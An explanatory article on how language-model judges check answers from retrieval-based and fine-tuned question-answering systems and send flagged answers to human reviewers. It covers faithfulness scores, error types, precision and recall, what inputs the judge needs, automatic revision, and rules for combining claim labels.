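# Language models as judges that flag wrong answers for human correction

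## How a judge model fits into an answering system

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that reads another model's answer and reports whether the answer is acceptable. Organisations use judges to check systems that answer questions from customers, staff or the public, because these systems produce far more text than people can read. A flag is a judge's report that an answer is wrong or doubtful. In many organisations, flagged answers go to a person, who either corrects them or finds that they were right.

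Pairing judges with human reviewers is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied deployed systems in which language models carry out multi-step tasks. Of the 31 practitioners who answered a question about how they evaluate those systems, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on model judges. Every team interviewed that used a judge also had human reviewers. These teams sent answers to experts when the judge had low confidence, and checked a random sample of the rest.

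The practice dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of human raters to compare chatbots (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). The judge read a question and two replies and picked the better one. In other variants, it scored a single reply or graded it against a known solution. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences about as often as people's choices matched each other's. But the better of two replies can still be wrong, so an organisation that wants to catch wrong answers needs a separate verdict on each one.

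Tools for that purpose followed within months, and they grew up around retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering a question from passages that software fetches from a document collection at the time of asking. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed scoring RAG systems without any human-written answers to compare against. Their three scores cover whether the answer follows from the passages, whether it addresses the question, and whether the passages are free of irrelevant matter. For the first of these, which they call faithfulness, a model splits the answer into a set of short statements S and decides for each one whether the passages support it. If V is the set of supported statements, the score is

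F = |V| / |S|

so an answer with five statements, four of them supported, scores 0.8. Later tools include ARES, which trains small judges for the job, and RAGChecker, which diagnoses retrieval and generation separately; *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) traces this lineage. An answer is grounded when the source passages support all its claims, whether or not the passages are true, and a judge that compares an answer with its passages performs a grounding check.

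### One question through a retrieval system

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system that answers questions from the British government's published guidance. In May 2026, the government opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app, which then had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the official record of the system, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. It describes a test version in enough detail to follow one question through it.

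A user asks how to apply for a UTR, the number that identifies a taxpayer to the tax authority. Simple pattern-matching rejects questions that contain a phone number, e-mail address or card number, but this one passes. A language model then classifies the question, because greetings and requests for advice need different handling from questions about guidance. The developers had already split about 100,000 pages of guidance into roughly 700,000 chunks and indexed them with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The same model converts the question, and a search returns the chunks closest to it in meaning. The answering model, at that time Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, receives the question and the chunks and writes an answer with links to the source pages.

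The answer then goes through another language-model check, and the user receives it only if it passes. DSIT describes this check as a filter for advice, language, tone and quality, and does not list comparing the answer with the retrieved chunks among its tasks. The team measures groundedness during development, when it uses model judges to test the system. After an answer is sent, automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for human review (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

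Suppose the system also ran a grounding check, and the answer about UTRs contained a deadline that appears in none of the chunks. The judge would flag the answer, and a reviewer would open it alongside the question and the chunks. The deadline may be correct and appear on a page that the search missed, in which case the search needs fixing. The answering model may have invented it, in which case the answer, and perhaps the model's instructions, need correcting. Or the guidance may omit a deadline that it should include, and needs to be updated. The reviewer can tell these cases apart only if the system kept a record of what it retrieved, which is why Databricks' *Introduction to evaluation & monitoring RAG applications* recommends logging the intermediate steps of every request along with its input and output.

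Corrections to the documents themselves need particular care, since one bad edit can spoil many later answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support desk where the judge's verdicts include a marker for gaps in the document collection. A person there must confirm a verdict before it leads to an edit.

### What changes in a fine-tuned system

A fine-tuned system stores knowledge in the model itself. Developers train a general model further on the organisation's own examples, often questions paired with approved answers, and the resulting model may then answer without retrieving anything. This design is less common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 5 of 20 case studies used supervised fine-tuning, and four of those five combined the fine-tuned model with off-the-shelf ones. Fine-tuning is less suited to content that changes often. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an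 archived government case study, this is why RAG produced more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning would.

Without retrieval, there are no passages to use in a grounding check. The judge can instead rely on its training, which will seldom cover an organisation's internal rules, or compare the answer with a reference answer, which a person has written or approved. Reference answers usually exist for test questions but not for users' new questions. The reviewer also has no cited page to open, and corrections take longer to have effect. When an editor fixes a faulty page, a RAG system can retrieve the corrected version as soon as the index updates, but a fine-tuned model will keep giving the old answer until someone retrains it or intercepts that answer another way.

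The errors are also hard to anticipate. The model in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training examples, but recalled nothing correctly about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Fine-tuning can even make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts new to it. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy held steady. An organisation that teaches a model about its new products may therefore find new errors on topics the training didn't cover, and a review confined to the new material would miss them.

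### Kinds of wrong answer

A RAG system can contradict the passages it retrieves, even when they are the right ones. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the errors in nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from supplied text. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives 20 to 32 weeks.

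More often the models added claims that were not in the source, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues counted these additions as errors even where they might be true, because a model's stored knowledge is often out of date and RAG applications usually forbid unsupported facts. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, use the terms intrinsic for a contradiction and extrinsic for a claim that cannot be verified from the context. A grounding check can in principle detect both, because comparing the answer with the passages reveals both.

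A judge that only checks an answer against the retrieved passages cannot detect errors in those passages. If a page of guidance gives last year's fee and the answer repeats it, the judge passes the answer because the page supports it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the passages, which can come from a reference answer, a reviewer who knows the fee or, less reliably, the judge's own training.

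A grounding check can also miss problems caused by incomplete sources, because it tests only the claims an answer makes, not what it omits. If the passages cover two of the three conditions for a benefit and the answer lists those two, the faithfulness score is a perfect 1. One remedy is to assess the sources separately. *The RAT* (2026) gives one judge only the question and the documents to decide whether the documents suffice, and uses another judge to assess the answer. The importance of this problem depends on the service. At GOV.UK Chat, inaccurate answers often address some parts of a question but not others, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

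An answer can also be correct without support from the page it cites. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers, with an added check that compares each answer with its cited page. Of 41 multiple-choice answers in development, 25 had support on the cited page. Blanking the other 16 cut accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537, or from 37 right answers to 22. So 15 of the 16 unsupported answers had been right, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones. The check worked as designed, but on this data it gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. The sample is small, and the answering model apparently knew many of the papers from its training. It would not know an organisation's private documents from training, so an unsupported claim about those is probably a much stronger sign of error.

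### Checking before or after the answer is sent

A judge model can check an answer before the user sees it or score it afterwards. GOV.UK Chat's final check runs before the answer is shown, so every user waits for it, including the large majority whose answers are fine. The service takes an average of 10.7 seconds for the whole process, including the check, and users in tests were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. Checking answers first also conflicts with streaming, which displays an answer as the model writes it, because the check needs the whole answer and the user would already have seen it. Government Digital Service is considering streaming and expects to have to redesign some of its safeguards for it.

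A small checking model need not add much delay. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes 36 milliseconds per call and checks each piece of an answer while the answering model writes the next, so the total added delay stays at about 36 milliseconds. That filter looks for unsafe content, though, and comparing each claim with several pages of source text takes more computation. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, call delay a notable drawback of the delivery company DoorDash's blocking check.

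A delay hardly matters for many systems. Fifteen of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. Systems like these have time for a slow judge, and even a human reviewer, before an answer is sent.

Scoring answers after they are sent adds no delay and allows a larger judge, but a wrong answer reaches the user before it can be flagged. A user who reads the wrong tax deadline may act on it before a reviewer sees the flag. The organisation can still contact that user, if it knows who they are, and keep other users from getting the same answer.

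Blocking does harm when the judge is mistaken, because it withholds correct answers. In *RAGAL*, the judge was first told to compare the assistant's answers with what a human operator had done. The assistant could only propose actions, not carry them out, and the judge marked it down for this so often that it reported a hallucination rate of 60%. People who audited 20 of the verdicts noticed the fault, and the team restarted the queue. Because the judge was scoring answers after the fact, the mistake only wasted some computing time. If the judge had been blocking answers, it would have stopped most of them. This is a good reason to run a new judge in the background for a while before letting it block answers.

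### Recall, precision and false-flag rate

Three numbers measure how well a judge separates wrong answers from correct ones. The table shows the results of an invented judge on 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. That share is realistic, because Government Digital Service puts the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat at 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
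| Correct answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 7 of 16, or 44%. The false-flag rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Reviewers who check the 16 flagged answers will learn the precision but not the recall, because the three missed errors are among the 84 answers that nobody reviews.

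Precision depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. If 30 of the 100 were wrong and the judge kept the same recall and false-flag rate, it would flag 21 wrong answers and 7 correct ones, and precision would rise to 75% even though the judge had not improved. Error rates do vary this much between models. On the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, which used models from 2023, 5% of GPT-4's answers contained a marked error, against 52% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. A judge's precision on one system is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another unless both error rates are known.

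A judge can catch most wrong answers and still flag many correct ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports a recall of 53.8% for one judge working alone, counting a completed task as the positive case. The judge therefore recognised 53.8% of the successes and wrongly failed the other 46.2%, which is its false-flag rate. The reported precision of 66.7% and accuracy of 75.6% imply that it caught about 87% of the failures. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which outcome each paper counts as positive, because the 53.8% here could be misread as the share of failures caught.

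*ECG-LLM* (2025) reports the same pattern for fine-tuned cardiology models. A human expert reviewed a random subset of the judge's verdicts, agreed with every pass, and considered nearly half of the flagged answers correct. Recall in that subset was 100% and precision a little over 50%, so a reviewer checking the flagged answers would spend about half the time on answers that needed no correction.

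## What the judge is shown

A judge can catch a wrong answer only if its input or training lets it distinguish that answer from a correct one. The organisation controls the input, which may be the answer alone or may also include the question, the retrieved passages, the answering model's instructions or a reference answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case from *RAGTruth* in which a judge flagged a wrong reply only when it was also shown the source passages. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. Human annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source. The judge found no error in any of three separate runs when it was given only the reply. When it was given the passages as well, it flagged the reply and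 pointed to the first passage, which gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot and possibly as much as $500.

The mistake cannot be detected from the reply alone, because the same reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. Let y be the reply and w the passages, and let a(y, w) state whether the reply is acceptable given those passages. A judge that receives only y returns the same verdict J(y) whether the passages omit the cost (w₁) or give a price (w₂). But a(y, w₁) is true and a(y, w₂) is false, so the judge is wrong in one of the two cases, however capable it is. Knowing typical building costs would not help, because the reply makes a claim about what the passages contain.

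### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on seven public datasets by running the same judge with the same prompt twice, once with the source material and once without it. They call the judge without the source "blind". Their main comparison used three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the last of which costs 10 to 17 times as much as the first. One of their measures is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to wrong and correct items:

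balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false-flag rate)

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, paying for the strongest model barely improved the score. The document also cut the share of supported claims wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%, which would leave a reviewer with about a third as many needless flags to check.

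A harder test on *RAGTruth* required the judge to quote the faulty text. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, while the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with it. With the source, Opus scored 0.476, so a stronger judge did help once it could compare the answer with the source.

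A judge that isn't shown the source can still find most errors while wrongly flagging many correct sentences. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the original article found 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it found 84% of the faulty sentences and flagged only 31% of the correct ones. An organisation that looked only at recall would have preferred the judge without the article.

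Showing the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on conversations and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English, giving the judge the English text lowered recall by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

There are reasons for some caution about these results. All three authors work for Hosho, a company in the field. They derived many of their predictions from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's theory of how machines regulate themselves. They recorded the predictions before the experiments, but in a private repository that outsiders could not check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed, so the findings depend on the measurements, not the theory.

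Some of those measurements also depend on another language model, which decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. In one comparison on *RAGTruth*, showing the judge the source raised recall from 65% to 91% when measured this way, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter method based on quoted text. The results for the 1,100 claims and the F1 scores use neither method, so they are the most reliable results in the study.

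### How much of the source, and in what form

A judge may need very little of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the text. Its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it had the full source, and false flags rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. These figures come from 166 answers and rely on the model-based matching. The choice of sentences mattered. When the judge received everything except those sentences, its false flags nearly tripled.

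Showing the judge the wrong passages can be worse than showing it none. When the researchers replaced the true source with one from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false flags per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it saw no source. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points. A judge should therefore receive the passages that the answering model used. If it runs its own search and finds the wrong pages, it may flag many sound answers.

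Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false flags from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but lowered recall by half a point. Reviewers can also start from the cited sentence when they check a complaint. Asking the judge to restate the source before giving a verdict made it less accurate on summaries.

Showing the judge the question without the source can make it flag more correct answers. On short factual questions, the blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it received the answer alone and 54% when it also received the question. The judge may be answering the question itself and flagging answers that differ from its own. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

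A small model can sometimes replace the large language model as the checker. When shown the source, a small model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another found 93% of the marked errors in *RAGTruth*, compared with 92% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false flags. The researchers first had to combine the small model's many small comparisons into a map of claims and evidence. However, when summaries paraphrased their source, it flagged 92% of the correct ones.

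### Showing whether a source is still current

To catch answers that rest on outdated sources, an organisation can give the judge a record of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this on 48 replaced internet standards. For each one, the judges saw an answer that cited the old standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement. When they were also given a correct entry from the record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations.

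The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these 24 cases from the texts alone, but it caught only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. In most of the missed cases, the judge reported no problem, although its input still contained the evidence of a replacement.

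A warning that the record was incomplete brought the first three judges back to 22, 23 and 17 catches, but Gemma only to 5. It also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 again flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, whereas it had flagged none when shown the record without the warning. The test covers a single collection of documents, but the warning adds only one sentence to the prompt, and few organisations can be sure their own record is complete.

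### A reference answer beside the source

Whether an organisation's approved answers help the judge depends on how many different answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct, human-written summary along with the news article and asked it to check another summary of the same article. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences flagged rose from 31% to 70%. When the judge had the reference summary but not the article, it did no better than when it had neither.

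Two good summaries of an article can select different facts. A judge that relies on the reference summary will flag a true sentence that the reference omits, even when the article supports it. The researchers think comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, which would explain why the judge relied on the reference summary when it also had the article, but they did not test this.

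The result reversed for questions with one correct answer. The judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer alone and 0.852 with the source text alone. Adding the reference to the source text raised the score by about 0.05. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because a correct answer often repeats the reference almost word for word. A judge for a support desk could use an approved answer to check a fee or a deadline, but should rely on the guidance itself to check an explanation.

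In *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, the judge checks open-ended answers against the evidence available on the date in question rather than against the benchmark's reference response.

### When a system revises its answers on the judge's reports

Some systems send the judge's report back to the answering model, which then rewrites its answer without human review. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The blind judge saw only the response. After the answering model revised its responses once using this judge's reports, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it a report, the share rose to 87%.

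The reports made responses worse because revisions based on them broke constraints that had already been met. Revising with a report fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while revising without one fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and edits meant to fix something else broke the other 146. Further rounds of revision made the responses even worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

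Most deployed judges see more than this one did. In a follow-up on the same subset, the judge also received the user's request, but with the constraints removed, as happens when they are in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive. Acting on its reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, leaving it about 14 points below the share met after revision without a report. A judge therefore needs the answering model's standing instructions as well as the user's request, at least when it checks whether an answer follows them.

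The researchers repeated the experiment on factual questions and arithmetic, where "the source" means the supporting text and the problem statement.

| After one round of revision | Constraints met | Factual questions correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's reports | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Reports from the judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
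| Exact reports from a checker with the answers | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The test on factual questions is the closest to ordinary use, because the blind judge saw the question there and lacked only the supporting text. Its reports lowered accuracy, but barely more than simply telling the model to revise. On arithmetic, simply telling the model to revise did far more harm than the blind judge's reports, perhaps because the model had nothing to check a finished solution against and changed correct answers.

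All these figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, reports written with the source improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points. Blind reports again lowered results on all three, although the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error. The benefit of reports written with the source therefore depended on which model wrote them. A human reviewer can reject a mistaken flag before it changes an answer, but automatic revision removes that safeguard.

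### Judging a fine-tuned system without passages

Without passages, the judge of a fine-tuned system has to rely on its own knowledge, a reference answer or a search.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how far a judge can rely on its own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

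The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
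| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were close to useless on questions they could not answer themselves. Letting GPT-4o write its own reference first did not help; its kappa on those questions was 0.13. With a human-written reference, agreement rose to a useful level for every judge.

These models date from 2024. A stronger judge will be able to answer more such questions about public knowledge, like accounting rules, but will improve much less on questions about a company's internal procedures. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, a 2026 benchmark, provides more recent evidence of the same weakness. Models detected altered financial text much better when they could compare it with the original.

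### What a good reference answer requires

Judges do worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a correct human-written one and 0.21 with a version that people had edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the existing benchmark and found faults in 15.

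Good references take a long time to produce. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to write, answer and verify. But people do not have to write every reference. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones. An organisation could therefore have its experts check the model's drafts and write references only for the questions it gets wrong.

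A judge and a human can disagree about partial answers even when the reference is correct. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 330 answers, with the question and the reference shown for each. Its agreement with human labels was 69% under a strict rule and 84% under a looser one that also accepted incomplete answers.

### When the judge's knowledge contradicts the reference

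A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told 13 judge models to grade against whatever reference they received. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference.

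An organisation would meet this problem when a rule has changed since the judge was trained, or when the organisation's own rule differs from the usual one. The judge would then flag correct answers because they contradict what it learned. Plausible replacements are closer to this situation than random ones, so the smaller drop is the better guide to it.

Instructions may not be enough to stop a judge from using outside knowledge. The judge prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) forbids this and allows the judge to use only the question, the reference and the candidate answer. Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem for their judges.

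The choice of model made more difference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, but infers this from GPT-5.2's behaviour on other tasks where the supplied text contradicted its knowledge. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence, though it covers public facts, not an organisation's private rules. A team can test its own judge in a similar way by collecting approved answers that differ from common knowledge and counting how many the judge flags.

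### Letting the judge look things up

When there is no reference answer, the judge can search for evidence, either for every answer or only when it is unsure. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives its judge tools for querying the US regulator's database of company filings and for reading spreadsheets. It compares the judge with and without detailed marking criteria from experts, but the judge has the tools in both cases, so the comparison does not show how much looking up evidence helps.

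A web search can confirm a tax rate or a published price but will not find an internal procedure. To check answers about internal procedures, the organisation can index the documents its training examples were based on and retrieve the relevant passages for the judge, even though the answering model never uses them. The task is then a grounding check again, provided that the search finds the right passages and someone keeps the documents up to date.

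## How the judge reaches a verdict

A judge that has both the answer and its source passages can check the answer one claim at a time or assess it as a whole. The *Ragas* faithfulness score comes from checking each claim, but a judge can also combine its claim labels in other ways.

### Splitting the answer and labelling the claims

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce mistakes. For example, "It must be renewed within 30 days" is impossible to check alone because the reader cannot tell what "it" refers to. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) therefore requires every claim to make sense without the question and forbids adding anything the answer does not state. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell the splitting model to copy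 claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases may correct a mistake the judge should find. But copied claims keep their pronouns, which the researchers call their system's main bottleneck because a claim without a clear subject can look like a contradiction.

Three labels cover most cases: supported, contradicted and not mentioned. Separating the last two helps the reviewer, because a claim the passages don't mention may still be true. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a tool for testing company question-answering systems, combines contradicted and unmentioned claims under "unsupported" and adds a label for partial support.

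*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from clinical guidelines. One guideline passage says when to withhold or delay a maintenance dose of magnesium sulfate, a drug for dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. The table shows an invented answer checked against that passage.

| Claim in the answer | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the dose if the knee reflexes are absent | Agrees | Supported |
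| Withhold it if urine output falls below 30 ml an hour | Agrees | Supported |
| Measure urine output over the previous four hours | Agrees | Supported |
| The dose can be delayed instead of withheld | Agrees | Supported |
| Withhold it if breathing falls below 6 breaths a minute | Below 16 | Contradicted |

A nurse who followed this answer would give the next dose to a woman breathing ten times a minute, when the guideline is to withhold it.

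### Combining the labels

The magnesium answer has a *Ragas* faithfulness score of 4/5, or 0.8, because four of its five claims are supported. The score would be the same if the fifth claim were a harmless remark that is not in the passage, so no threshold can separate the two answers. Adding 15 supported claims would raise the score to 19/20, or 0.95, with the dangerous instruction still in the answer. Giving half marks for partial support can also raise the score. *WinSyn* defines a partially supported claim as one with related evidence that does not fully confirm it. A judge could apply that label to the breathing claim, and the original answer would then score 4.5/5, or 0.9.

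Under the strictest-label rule, the whole answer takes the worst label given to any of its claims. One contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted, even if every other claim is correct, so the judge flags the magnesium answer.

The price is more false flags, because each extra claim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly faults a correct claim with probability e, independently each time. The chance that it flags a fully correct answer with n claims is

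1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 5%, that is 23% for an answer with five claims and 64% for one with twenty.

Results from Oukelmoun and colleagues show the same trade-off. Their system cuts the source into up to 31 overlapping parts of different sizes. A small entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another, then compares each claim with each part:

score(claim) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

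The system flags an answer if any claim in it scores zero or less. On news summaries, it found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, with a precision of 58% to 64%. When the same entailment model compared the whole summary with the whole article in one step, it found only 52%, but with a precision of 83%. The two methods also divided the source differently, so splitting the summary may not explain the whole difference. On summaries of conversations, precision was only 21% to 22%, so nearly four in five flags were false.

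Scoring by severity is a compromise between the two rules. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, deducts 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and it counts several false claims with the same cause as one error. A mistake about the breathing limit would lose far more points than a wrong page number. But the judge also has to decide how serious each error is, and it can get that wrong too.

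The human labels used to compare these rules may be too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports confirmed errors in sentences that human annotators had marked as faithful, including a distorted figure for the growth in sales-tax collection. A strict judge that catches such an error appears, when compared with the human labels, to have raised a false flag.

### One question, a score or a checklist

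The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the judge a single question about the whole answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this with claim splitting, using the same judge models and inputs. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. On answers that repeated common misconceptions or copied the reference, splitting was about as accurate as judging the whole answer, or slightly more accurate (96% to 98%, compared with 93% to 97%).

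Splitting did much worse when the answer left something out. Zhang cut reference answers in half and counted how often each judge recognised that they were incomplete.

| Judge | Whole answer | Answer split into claims | Reference split into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 56% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 46% | 13% | 75% |

When the judge splits an answer into claims, the resulting list doesn't include anything the answer left out. Splitting the reference into claims puts those missing points on the list, but it used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than judging the answer whole. Splitting both used even more tokens and caught fewer incomplete answers than splitting the reference alone.

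The test's unusual design may have put splitting the reference at a disadvantage. The output format put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that followed it decided before writing the list. The complete answers were also exact copies of the reference, which made them especially easy to pass. When Zhang labelled 60 answers from the three datasets, nine that the main test counted as incomplete seemed acceptable to him or her. Under those labels, splitting the reference ranked last among the methods. An organisation therefore has to decide whether incomplete answers count as errors before it chooses a method.

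Numerical scales are also common. Mistral AI's *Evaluating RAG with LLM as a Judge* (2025) suggests scales such as 0 to 3 or 1 to 10, as well as true-or-false verdicts and grades from "Excellent" to "Bad". Average scores can show whether a system is improving, but someone has to choose the score below which an answer goes to a reviewer.

Combining several scores into one can hide a serious error, just as averaging can. The judge in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, built at Dell, gives eight scores between 0 and 1 and calculates their weighted sum. Grounding has the largest weight, 0.20, so an answer that scores 0 for grounding and 1 for everything else would still total 0.80. An answer that corrupts a command or an error code could total 0.90, because that criterion has a weight of 0.10. The total is useful for comparing two versions of a system, but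 a flag should depend on the individual scores.

A judge can use a checklist of yes-or-no criteria and flag an answer that fails any of them. The judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) answers five such questions about whether a response is faithful to its context, and a single "no" marks the response as a hallucination. The failed criterion shows the reviewer what kind of fault to look for, but not where it is in the text unless the judge must quote it.

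### What the prompt has to settle

A judge needs a definition of an error. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* (Biswas and Vernier) describes a judge from the software-monitoring company Datadog that lists every disagreement between an answer and its context and labels each one a contradiction or an unsupported claim. Customers choose whether to flag both or only contradictions. A medical service would probably want to flag both, while a shopping assistant that may draw on general knowledge could flag only contradictions.

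The definition should also cover advice, arithmetic and common knowledge that the passages don't contain. *WinSyn* has its judge count common knowledge as supported. Passages can also contradict each other. Ren found 16 cases in which two guidelines gave MAM-AI conflicting advice. In one case, the first guideline said to repeat an emergency contraceptive pill after vomiting within three hours, while the second set the limit at two hours. A judge could fault an answer that followed either guideline for contradicting the other, so the prompt should provide a separate label for conflicting sources.

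Refusals need an explicit rule too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested questions that the supplied text answers only in part, where an assistant should admit what it doesn't know. The standard *Ragas* faithfulness score was below 1 for all 20 responses, including the five that the author considered free of added claims. *Ragas* counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because no passage contains them. Under the strictest-label rule, such a judge would flag every honest admission of ignorance. A better prompt gives refusals their own label so that the organisation can review them separately. A refusal may still be a fault if the passages contained the answer.

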